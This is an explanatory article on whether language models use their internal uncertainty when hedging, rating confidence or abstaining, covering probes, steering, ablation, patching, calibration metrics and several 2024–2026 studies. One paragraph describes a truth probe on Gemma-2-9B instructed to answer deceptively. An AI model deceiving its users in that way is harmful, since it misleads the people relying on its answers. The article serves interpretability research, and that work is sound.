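# Whether Language Models Use Their Internal Uncertainty When They Hedge, State Confidence or Abstain

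## What it means for a model to use its own uncertainty

Language models' wrong answers tend to read much like their right ones, but the numbers a model computes while answering often carry information about whether the answer is right. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, found confidence information in those numbers that the models' own confidence ratings did not fully reflect. Whether a model uses this information when it words an answer cautiously, rates its confidence or declines to answer is a separate, causal question.

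*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) includes a trivia question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The options are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate, and the answer key has Sugeno. A model might pick Tanaka and, when a user asks how sure it is, reply "Almost certain". (This reply is made up, but models produce many like it.) The model may have had no internal signal that distinguished this answer from the ones it gets right. In that case no report could have flagged the error, and the model needs more knowledge or has to lower its confidence across the board. Or it may have had such a signal and replied "Almost certain" regardless, in which case it already had the information a better report would need.

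### Signals and reports

For every token (a word or piece of a word), a model holds a vector of numbers at every layer, called a hidden state. Each layer reads the vector and adds its own output to it, so the state after any layer is a running sum, usually called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the methods in this field, writes the sum as the initial embedding plus the outputs of all the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and all the feed-forward blocks, which transform the vector at a single token. The additive form matters later because an experimenter can add another term to the sum.

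A model's hidden states contain an accuracy signal if they can be used to predict whether its answer is right. Researchers usually test for this signal with a probe, a simple predictor of the form ŷ = g(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state and the experimenter fits w and b on examples with known outcomes. The signal could reflect how often the subject came up in training, or how strongly the model favored one candidate answer over the others, rather than an assessment of whether the answer is correct.

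Several measures of uncertainty can be taken from a model's output, and they can disagree. The answer probability is the probability of the chosen answer under the model's output distribution. Researchers often rescale it to match observed accuracy and call the result calibrated log-probability. A related measure, semantic entropy, is how widely many sampled answers to one question spread over different meanings. Neither quantity appears in the text, and many commercial systems do not expose the probabilities. That is a large part of why researchers are interested in stated confidence, also called verbal or verbalized confidence, which is a number or class that the model gives when asked how sure it is. The DeepMind experiments use ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range.

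Hedging means using words of doubt in the answer, such as "maybe" or "I am not sure". Abstention means declining to answer, either by writing "I don't know" or by choosing an equivalent option. A model could hedge in its prose and still give 95 out of 100 when asked for its confidence, so a finding about one of these outputs may not apply to the others. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) checked that none of the short answers in their data contained a hedging word, because a "confidence" direction in the model's activations might otherwise have represented hedging.

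### Calibration and discrimination

"Overconfident" can refer to two different faults, poor calibration and poor discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, and it can also distinguish them while being poorly calibrated. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and states 70% confidence for every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for finding the errors. If an equally accurate model states 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong, its ratings identify every error even though it is badly overconfident.

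Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. It groups answers of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting by group size. The constant 70% model scores 0. The overconfident model scores about 0.29 if its 98% and 99% answers fall in one group. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The constant model gets 0.5 and the overconfident model gets a perfect 1. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and it reflects both calibration and discrimination. Lower is better, so the constant model does better on this measure, with 0.21 against 0.29.

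Poor calibration is easy to correct without changing the model. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before turning them into probabilities, with the constant chosen on separate questions to make the ECE small. In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues treat AUROC as unaffected by this, since the rescaling keeps the rank order of confidence. That is exactly true with two options, but with four, rescaling can change the order of some questions. It adds no information in either case. If a model states 70% confidence on every question, its reports contain no variation to rescale, and any improvement would have to come from its hidden states.

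If a probe separates a model's correct answers from its wrong ones well and the model's stated confidence does not, there is reason to suspect that the model has an uncertainty signal it isn't using. But the stated confidence may still depend on the signal noisily. Stated confidence that does separate them well doesn't prove that the model uses the signal either, because it could be based on something else.

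### Three causal structures

Suppose a probe finds an accuracy signal in a model, and the model's stated confidence is somewhat higher on right answers than on wrong ones. At least three arrangements would produce both results.

The accuracy signal may determine the confidence a model states, with a later part of the network converting the signal into "Likely" or "Almost certain". If so, an overconfident answer means that the signal was misleading on that question or that the conversion produces wording too confident for the signal.

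Alternatively, the signal and the report may share a common cause, such as familiarity. A model is more often right about much-discussed subjects, and the same familiarity could raise its stated confidence without any estimate of whether the answer is correct. Confidence and accuracy would then rise and fall together, except on questions that have a familiar subject but an obscure answer. Kumaran and colleagues, in their study of stated confidence, borrow a related distinction from the psychology of decisions. On a first-order account, the evidence that determines the answer also determines the confidence. On a second-order account, confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the answer, which uses partly independent information and can therefore detect a mistake after the choice.

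The report may instead come from a learned tendency to give high ratings, which vary little or vary with things unrelated to correctness. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes roughly this pattern in small chat-trained models, and calls it a readout failure. The models report near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong, while probes on the same items still distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

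Real networks may mix all three sources. A model's reported confidence might be high by default and vary slightly with the accuracy signal. It would then be useful to measure how much of the variation comes from each source.

Probing cannot tell these structures apart. Earlier work had largely assumed that a model uses the information a probe finds in it, an assumption Belinkov (2021) questioned in *Probing Classifiers*. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe a tiny network in which a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. The network takes three numbers i, j and k, and computes the intermediate values i + j, i + j + k, and k. Its output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so it outputs only the middle value. A probe on the first value reads i + j perfectly and a probe on the last reads k perfectly, but neither value affects the output.

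Vectors in large networks have thousands of entries and hold much information that later layers never use. Probes can also miss information that a model does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which studied image models that count objects, found some tokens that carried the count but didn't affect the prediction, and others that affected it even though probes recovered little from them. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, and then confirm those hypotheses with interventions.

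### Interventions and what they predict

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state while the model runs:

h → h + αv

Here v is a direction and α is a strength that the experimenter chooses. Researchers commonly compute v as a difference of means, by averaging the hidden states from each of two groups of trials and subtracting one average from the other. Ablation instead removes activity. It can replace an activity with zero or with its average over many inputs, or it can remove just one direction w from the state by subtracting (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, which leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. Patching copies activity from one run of the model into another and checks which behaviors carry over.

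These operations give different results for the three structures, provided the experimenter can isolate the accuracy signal. The predictions below are for the pure cases.

| Operation | Accuracy signal drives the report | Common cause | Separate habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for correctness | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Steering the accuracy signal alone | Report moves | No change | No change |
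| Ablating the accuracy signal alone | Report stops tracking correctness | No change | No change |
| Patching in only the accuracy signal from a right answer | Report rises | No change | No change |
| Patching in the whole hidden state from a right answer | Report rises | Report rises, because the cause travels too | Rises only if the other run was also more assertive |
| Steering the report's own source | Same as steering the accuracy signal | Moves the report and the accuracy signal together | Moves the report and leaves the accuracy signal alone |

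In the ablation row, the important outcome is that the model's reports stop tracking whether its answers are correct, which AUROC would detect. A drop in the average rating alone could come from general damage. An ablation could also leave the average unchanged even though the ratings no longer distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Most of the difficulty is in isolating the accuracy signal. The experimenter has no labelled version of it, and a difference of means between two groups of trials includes everything that differs between them.

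### Sorting by the report and sorting by correctness

What a steering experiment can show therefore depends on how its author sorted the trials.

Suppose the experimenter groups trials by whether stated confidence is high or low and takes the difference between the groups' mean activations. That difference will contain whatever the network uses to produce high ratings, so adding it will raise the ratings under all three structures. A model that uses its accuracy signal would have such a direction, and so would a model that merely tends to give high ratings regardless of accuracy. The result shows that the report can be steered, and perhaps where in the network, but not whether the steered direction is related to accuracy.

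Now suppose the experimenter sorts by whether the answer was right, using an answer key instead of the model's own report. If adding the right-minus-wrong vector raises stated confidence or lowers the abstention rate, that may show that the accuracy signal affects the report. This experiment could also find no effect, which is very unlikely when the sorting is based on the model's report.

Published vectors do not always belong clearly to one of the two kinds. In the study of stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the average state of 25 "No chance" trials from that of 25 "Almost certain" trials. The model had answered all fifty correctly, so the vector cannot contain a difference between right and wrong answers. That was a sensible choice for their purpose, which was to locate where the network forms its rating. The abstention study also used only correct trials, but sorted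 them by the calibrated probability of the best answer minus that of the abstain option. The resulting vector is somewhere between the two kinds because it reflects the model's output distribution, which may track accuracy well or badly.

Sorting by correctness is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for determining whether a model uses its uncertainty. The following example, with made-up numbers, shows why.

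Let the hidden state consist of two numbers, (u, s). The first, u, is evidence that the answer is right. The second, s, is assertiveness. The model's stated confidence follows the rule

score = 50 + 10s

so u has no influence on the score at all. Suppose also that trials with high u tend to have higher s, as they would if familiarity raised both. Say the high-u group exceeds the low-u group by 1 in u and by 0.6 in s.

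By construction, the model does not use its evidence when it reports confidence, but several results could suggest that it does. A probe reads u without error. The score is on average 6 points higher on high-u trials, so stated confidence discriminates to some degree between right and wrong answers. Adding the difference vector v = (1, 0.6) to the state raises the score by 10 × 0.6 = 6, and adding it with α = 2 raises the score by 12, so the vector has a causal effect that grows with the dose.

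As a check, we can remove the s component from the vector, leaving (1, 0). Adding this trimmed vector at any strength doesn't change the score. If the rule were score = 50 + 10u instead, the full and trimmed vectors would each raise the score by 10. The full vector raises the score under both rules, so only the trimmed one distinguishes them. Ablation supports the same conclusion. Fixing u at its average leaves every score unchanged, while fixing s at its average gives every trial the same score.

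Instead of trimming, the experimenter can match trials by comparing high-u and low-u trials that have the same s. The difference vector then has no s component. For a real model, this would mean comparing right and wrong answers that received the same stated confidence.

Both remedies have drawbacks. In a real network s has no label and may spread over several directions, so trimming can leave some of it behind and produce a false positive. Trimming can also produce a false negative. Suppose that an early layer reads u and writes the result into s, and that a later layer reads s to produce the score. The model then uses its evidence through s, but an experimenter who trims away s at the later layer will find no effect and may wrongly conclude that the model does not use the evidence. A null result at one layer is therefore weak support for that conclusion, and the better experiments repeat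 the intervention across many layers and token positions.

### What can change an output and what the model needs

Steering can show that pushing a model's activations along some direction changes its output, but not that the model normally uses that direction. Barez and colleagues therefore treat steering as evidence of causal influence and warn that a push may affect several features at once, or act through pathways the model does not normally use.

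Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how the second of these can mislead an experimenter who patches a single direction. The misleading direction combines a component that varies with the concept but has no effect on the output with one that could affect the output but normally stays constant. In the terms of the example (again with made-up numbers), let the state be (u, d), where d is always 0 in normal running and the score is 50 + 10d. One run has u = 2 and another has u = 0. Suppose we patch from the first run into the second along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The runs differ by √2 along that direction, so the patch adds (1, 1) to the state, which activates the dormant component d and raises the score from 50 to 60. Copying the whole state would have given (2, 0) and a score of 50. Comparing the two patches exposes the problem because,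 as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes, the dormant component stays unchanged when the whole state is patched.

Ablation tests whether a behaviour still occurs when part of the model is removed. If removing the accuracy signal destroys the relation between stated confidence and correctness, the model was relying on that signal, at least on those inputs. If removing it changes nothing, that is much weaker evidence that the model wasn't using it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates why with an OR gate, where either of two parts is enough to produce the output, so removing one has no effect while the other is still active. Some networks also have backup parts that become active only after another part is damaged. In one case the paper cites, the backup restored about 0.7 of the lost effect, so ablation revealed only 0.3 of the original part's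 contribution.

Patching can run in either direction. Copying activity from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the intact one tests whether the activity it replaces is necessary. If an output requires two parts together, as in an AND gate, restoring one of them achieves nothing, but corrupting either breaks the behaviour. If either part is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one has no effect. Running only one version can therefore miss part of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer patching between closely matched prompts, or replacing activity with an average, to setting it to zero, because zero has no special meaning inside the network and may put it in a state it never normally enters.

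Any of these operations may have an effect simply because it disturbs the model. Hidden states are sensitive enough that, according to *Many Are My Names* (2026), "almost any direction with a sufficient magnitude" produces some visible change. This is a serious problem for studying confidence, because a disturbed model may well give lower confidence ratings or abstain more often, which a reader could mistake for caution. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) even reports modest gains from random directions on a few tasks, including MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge.

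The standard control is therefore to repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and strength. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) does this with image-and-text models. If the random vectors have as much effect as the chosen one, the experiment gives no evidence that the chosen direction matters. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of only about 0.014 along any given direction, so adding one shows the effect of a change of that size with very little of the chosen direction in it.

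Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show how much the right comparison groups can add. They took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a model from Google, under instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the hidden state into thousands of learned features and found those on which the probe put most weight and those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. The two lists overlapped only weakly. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features 1%. The output remained a valid "True" or "False" throughout, so simple breakdown does not explain the flips. Without the random group, the 6% would be hard to interpret. Without the shared group, one might have concluded that the whole probe direction was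 nearly idle. (The best direction for reading a concept also need not be the best for changing it, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found for truthfulness and sentiment.)

But a comparison with random vectors doesn't address the confound in the worked example. The vector (1, 0.6) would have a much larger effect than random directions in any realistic number of dimensions, and the model would still not be using u. The random control rules out the size of the intervention as the explanation. Trimming or matching is needed to rule out a companion feature, and a study can pass one of these tests while failing the other.

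Patching has a similar problem, because a hidden state from another trial carries that trial's subject matter as well as its confidence. In their study of stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues addressed this by comparing swaps between trials with different ratings to swaps between trials with similar ratings. Both kinds of swap bring in another trial's content, so any extra shift from the first kind comes from whatever differs with the rating. However, they chose the donor trials, which supplied the hidden states, to differ in stated confidence, not in correctness. The same method could test whether the model uses the accuracy signal if the donors included right and wrong answers, each with high and low ratings. Evidence of use would be a shift that follows the donor's correctness when its rating is the same.

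## How far stated confidence departs from internal confidence

Before intervening on a model, researchers can measure its internal uncertainty and check how closely its hedges or confidence ratings match. They usually find a large gap, though its size depends on the internal measure, the task and how the model expresses its confidence.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured the gap for hedging. A model answers a factual question once and then 20 more times. Its confidence in the first answer is the share of the 20 that do not contradict it. The decisiveness of the answer is the probability that a reader would give it, judging only by the wording. (Google's Gemini Ultra made these judgments, and they broadly agreed with a survey of people.) For an answer with one claim,

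faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

The final score is the average of faithfulness at ten confidence levels, all weighted equally, so a model that is usually confident gets no extra credit for always sounding sure. A model that never hedges scores 0.5.

Five GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, because none of them hedged. Telling the models to hedge when unsure raised some of their scores. The highest was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on a question set with many obscure subjects.

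Even 0.70 is not a strong result, because a model that worded every answer as an even bet would score 0.75 if its confidence values were evenly spread, since their average distance from 0.5 would be 0.25. Indiscriminate hedging can therefore also raise a score above 0.5. Better evidence comes from comparing the wording of individual answers with the model's confidence in them, and Yona and colleagues found only a weak relation between the two, even in two of the best runs. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and stated some inconsistent ones without hedging. *MetaFaith* (2025) later tested a wider range of models and prompts and also found that models largely fail to match their wording to their uncertainty.

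### Thirty models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison for numerical ratings in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, most with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and the others were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests. On eight multiple-choice tasks, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The internal measure was the answer probability, computed over the available options.

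Stated and internal confidence correlate at 0.48 when each data point is the average for one model, task and prompt. Across individual questions, the average correlation is only 0.135, which corresponds to less than 2% of the variation in stated confidence. The higher correlation arises partly because instruction-tuned models score higher on both measures, which doesn't help a user decide which answers to doubt.

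| Average | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of rating with answer probability | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between rating and answer probability | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of the rating | 0.191 | 0.287 |
| ECE of the answer probability | 0.129 to 0.140 | 0.286 |

The difference in correlation narrowly misses statistical significance, while the differences in distance and in the ECE of the ratings are significant. The last row comes from a separate comparison in the same study. It complicates the idea that instruction tuning teaches a model to overstate a sound internal estimate, because the instruction-tuned models' answer probabilities were also overconfident and about as badly calibrated as their ratings. Those probabilities averaged 0.875, against roughly 0.6 for the base models, with no gain in accuracy.

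Zhang and colleagues did not separate the stages of instruction tuning, such as imitating written examples and training on human preferences, so they cannot tell which stage is responsible. They call their analysis "diagnostic rather than causal".

Irrelevant text in the prompt also changed the models' confidence ratings. In three models, praise before the question raised the average rating from 8.43 to 8.81 and cut the correlation between ratings and answer probability from 0.27 to 0.13. Unrelated sentences, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, raised the average to 8.65. Telling the models to make their ratings reflect their output probabilities had no significant effect.

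The gap was narrower on some open-ended questions, where the study used semantic entropy over five sampled answers as the internal measure. For ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models, the published correlations on trivia questions average about 0.40 after instruction tuning and 0.19 before it. On questions about a passage in a conversation, the instruction-tuned average is only 0.08. A single figure for "the gap" would hide this variation. (Hedging, too, can diverge from semantic entropy, and researchers have used that mismatch to predict false answers.)

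### Scale, vocabulary and lost information

Stated and internal confidence can differ for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies. The model's stated numbers may be wrong but still rank its answers correctly, as when it gives 90 where 60 would be accurate and 95 where 80 would be. It may use words differently from people, for example by saying "very likely" about answers that are usually wrong. Or it may state the same confidence for answers on which its internal confidence differs, so the statement loses information.

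Stated confidence may differ from internal confidence only in scale or vocabulary, or it may lose information. One way to tell these apart is to replace each stated confidence level with the accuracy of answers given that level on a separate set of questions. This corrects for scale and vocabulary. If the corrected levels still separate right from wrong answers less well than the internal measure does, the remaining difference is lost information.

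Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, applied a version of this correction to words. They collected 115 expressions of uncertainty from psychology and decision research, with the average probability that people assign to each. They then fitted new values for each model that best predicted whether its answers were correct. For GPT-4o on science questions, the fitted value for "almost certain" was 0.677, compared with 0.92 for people, and the value for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853.

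With the human values, GPT-4o's wording had an AUROC of 0.41 on grade-school mathematics problems, worse than guessing. The fitted values raised it to about 0.6. Correcting a shifted scale would have barely changed the order of the answers, and hence the AUROC, so vocabulary accounts for part of this gap. But 0.6 is still modest, and on trivia questions several methods that compare repeated answers did better than the corrected wording, so some information was probably missing from the words altogether.

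The fitted values published for GPT-4o may give only the relative positions of the words, not probabilities. They are all multiples of 1/31 and run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, as they would if someone had rescaled a set of rounded scores to fill that range. "Likely" received 0.000, and it is implausible that GPT-4o is always wrong when it uses the word.

More importantly for the causal question, Duan and colleagues fitted the values to correctness, not to any internal state. If GPT-4o used "very likely" when its internal signal was strong but misleading, the fitted value would still be low. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) ask whether each expression goes with a stable level of the model's own estimated confidence.

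The 30-model study offers evidence that stated ratings lose information about internal confidence. Smaller base models gave mostly 8s and 10s, which leaves little room to distinguish one answer from another. The standard deviation of the ratings was 1.23 for the 14-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 and 0.71 for that of Qwen3, and the correlation between ratings and answer probability fell from 0.34 to 0.22 across the two generations. Models with more varied ratings tended to have higher correlations, but also larger distances between ratings and answer probabilities.

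### Models that reason in writing

The models above mostly gave their confidence ratings after little or no written reasoning. Reasoning models first write a long chain of thought, in which they try alternatives and check their work, and their ratings are often better.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, where the two kinds of model were about equally accurate, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the 85% or 95% confidence class.

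Their most informative comparison uses Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. Its reported AUROC on trivia questions rose from 0.650 without reasoning to 0.807 with it. However, the published results for Qwen3's reasoning mode match those for QwQ, a different model, to three decimals on every dataset. One set is probably a copying error, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Other results also suggest that reasoning helps. When the researchers interrupted reasoning models at successive points and asked for a confidence rating, the ratings generally improved as the reasoning progressed. Giving GLM-4-32B, a non-reasoning model, three examples of this style of reasoning raised its AUROC from 0.631 to 0.796.

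The model's final confidence rating still leaves out some of the information about likely errors in its reasoning text. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of the reasoning predicts errors about as well as the rating does, with longer reasoning more often ending in a wrong answer. The two signals are only loosely correlated. For 32-billion-parameter models, adding them together on a common scale predicted errors better than either one alone in 110 of 120 comparisons. For one model, counting a single word, usually "maybe", worked almost as well as measuring length, although the researchers picked the best word for each dataset after seeing the results.

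An answer's length is only a rough guide to whether that answer is right. In *U-Space* (2026), the median length of wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times that of right answers, but the two length distributions overlapped substantially.

Training for reasoning does not always improve a model's stated confidence ratings. When Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, its stated confidence became a worse predictor of whether its answers were correct, with the average AUROC falling from 0.618 to 0.559. The length of its output became a slightly better predictor, with the AUROC rising from 0.558 to 0.585.

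*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) disputes the conclusion that length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning training. In open-ended mathematics, switching reasoning on or off in the same Qwen3 models made no difference to how well length predicted errors. The strongest result, an AUROC of 0.965, came from a model with no reasoning training.

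Althoubi also found that reasoning can make internal measures of confidence less reliable. With reasoning on, a model's wrong answers agreed with one another more often in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on one mathematics test, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 0.379 to 0.509. Agreement among repeated answers, the measure that Yona and colleagues used, would therefore rate more errors as confident. In the same model, a higher answer probability predicted correct answers with reasoning off and errors with reasoning on. A gap between a reasoning model's confidence rating and such a measure could therefore be due to a flaw in the measure.

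### Through the text or through a hidden signal

Reasoning improves a model's confidence ratings, perhaps because the ratings summarize the doubts in the model's own text and do not draw on a separate hidden signal. Podolak and Verma (2025) argue for this in *Read Your Own Mind*. They tested DeepSeek R1-32B, a Qwen model trained to reason using the larger DeepSeek-R1's outputs, on 270 questions.

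When the model had to answer immediately, its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.56. The researchers then made it reason for longer by adding "Wait," whenever it was about to stop. On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%.

Podolak and Verma next gave the reasoning text to a separate reader model, GPT-4o-mini, without DeepSeek's final answer or rating. The reader listed the candidate answers in the text and predicted which one DeepSeek would give. The uncertainty score was the entropy of this prediction, which measures how widely the reader spread its probability over the candidates. With 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own rating. They conclude that DeepSeek has no directly accessible hidden measure of uncertainty and that its rating reflects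 the alternatives it has written down.

The experiment shows that the text contains enough information to match the rating's performance, but the conclusion goes further. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.57, so they often ranked the questions differently. The instructions also told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, and one published example contains the sentence "My confidence is high". In such cases, the reader could learn DeepSeek's confidence from what it had stated earlier.

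The model may have had a usable signal even if its confidence rating without reasoning was a poor guide to its errors. Semantic entropy across ten short answers, sampled from the same model without reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.88, so the model's output distribution must have held a good deal of information about its errors before it wrote any reasoning. Podolak and Verma did not probe the hidden states.

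Editing the text is a more direct test of whether the rating depends on it. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and then asked the model for a new answer and rating. These are the results on trivia questions:

| Reasoning given to the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
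| Without words of doubt | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| None | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives left accuracy unchanged but made the confidence ratings much worse, so the content of the text affects them. Removing words such as "maybe" made the model overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Nearly all its ratings were then either 95% or 65%, and the answers it rated at 65% were mostly wrong. The words of doubt seem to have affected how high the ratings were more than how they ranked the answers. Some of the effect could also come from the editing, since an edited text may be unlike anything the model would write.

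Yoon and colleagues also added "Wait," to make the models keep writing past their usual stopping point, and found no reliable improvement. This does not necessarily contradict Podolak and Verma, whose largest gains came from the first few hundred tokens.

There is also evidence that some models have a confidence signal before they start to reason. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a model that estimates the probability of future events. Probes recovered a well-calibrated confidence signal from its hidden states at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. Its forecast was also largely settled by then, but the probability it stated distorted the signal. The signal therefore did not come from reasoning, though a probe cannot show whether the model used it.

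The two routes can also combine if a hidden signal influences whether the model writes "wait" and considers another answer, and the rating then depends on what it has written. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) investigates the first step by measuring how a confidence direction in the hidden states affects backtracking, the number of answers proposed and the length of the reasoning. Separating the routes would take two experiments, one that changes the hidden signal with the text fixed and one that changes the text with the signal fixed.

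### Why a gap does not settle the causal question

Suppose a model computes its rating out of 10 by rounding its answer probability up to the next tenth, and nearly all its answer probabilities are above 0.9. Almost every rating will be 10, so the correlation between ratings and answer probabilities will be close to zero, even though the answer probability determines every rating. Lowering the answer probability to 0.4 would lower the rating to 4. Conversely, a common cause such as familiarity could produce a high correlation even if the rating did not depend on the answer probability.

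A correlation of 0.135 could thus come from a model that crudely converts its internal confidence into a rating, or from one that hardly uses its internal confidence. Ratings may also follow something other than accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that in reasoning models, they align more closely with whether the model later stands by its answer than with whether the answer is correct.

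The answer probability is also an output of the network, computed from the last hidden state. Kumaran and colleagues suggest in their abstention study that stated confidence and answer probability are both "lossy readouts" of a richer internal representation. If so, the 30-model study measured how much two readouts disagree, and either one could be further from that representation.

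## The direction in hidden states that controls hedging

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a direction in the hidden states that controls hedging. Such a direction would help explain what inside the network produces a hedge, which a weak match between a model's wording and its uncertainty doesn't show. The researchers worked mainly with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and with three sets of short factual questions. TriviaQA's questions come from trivia enthusiasts, NQ-Open's from Google searches, and PopQA's from a database of facts, many about obscure subjects.

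### Scoring how much an answer hedges

Ji and colleagues call their measure verbal uncertainty:

VU = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

Here P is the claim, U is the wording of the answer and C is the question. Pr is the probability that a listener would assign to the claim, which Yona and colleagues call decisiveness. If someone asks for the 29th largest city in England, "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has higher verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth", although both make the same claim.

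A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, judges how decisive each answer is. Its instructions include four examples with verbal uncertainty scores: 0.2 for an answer with "I think", 0.4 for one that opens with "I'm not really sure about this", 0.5 for one that offers two alternatives, and 1 for "I don't know". Four of the researchers also rated 50 answers, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the judge's. Each question's score is the average over several answers sampled from the model being tested, which is instructed to hedge if it is unsure.

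The measure therefore puts hedging and abstention on one scale, with refusals at the top. Yona and colleagues left refusals out of their comparison.

### Building the direction

The recipe is a difference of means, with the questions sorted by how the model answers them:

1. Rank the questions by verbal uncertainty, and take a group from the top of the ranking and a group from the bottom.
2. Run each question through the model and record the hidden state at the question's last token, at every layer.
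3. At each layer, average the states in each group and subtract the low-uncertainty average from the high-uncertainty one.
4. Divide the result by its length, which leaves a vector r of length 1.

The vector comes from the last token of the question, so it reflects what the network has computed before it starts to answer. From the middle layers onward, the two groups form visibly separate clusters, and the vectors from the three datasets point in similar directions. The researchers therefore used layers 15 to 31 in Llama and Mistral and layers 16 to 27 in Qwen.

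The vector's meaning depends on which questions are in the two groups. In their later experiments, Ji and colleagues required a verbal uncertainty of at least 0.9 for one group and at most 0.05 for the other. An openly doubtful answer scores only about 0.4, so a question can average 0.9 only if the model nearly always refuses to answer it. The vector is therefore probably closer to the difference between refusing and answering plainly than to the difference between hedging and not hedging.

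Adding a small amount of the direction does produce hedges, however. Without steering, Llama correctly named the Harlem as the third river around Manhattan. At steering strengths of 0.14 and 0.70, it still named the Harlem but added that it was not certain. At 1.4, it answered that it was "unable to verify the name of the third river".

### What steering changed

Ji and colleagues steered each model by adding αr to the hidden state of every token. Positive values of α raised verbal uncertainty and negative values lowered it, in all three models and on all three datasets, and larger values had larger effects. The vector from TriviaQA also worked on NQ-Open and PopQA.

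Qwen responded much less than the other two. The researchers attribute this to the normalisation in step 4. Qwen's hidden states are longer vectors, so adding a vector of length 1 changes them proportionally less.

The same kind of judge had sorted the questions and scored the steered answers, so the vector might have controlled some property of the text other than hedging that affects the judge's scores. To check this, the researchers re-sorted the questions by how closely the answers resembled stock phrases such as "Not a clue", as measured by an unrelated model. The vector built from this new sorting also changed the judge's scores, at least for Llama on TriviaQA.

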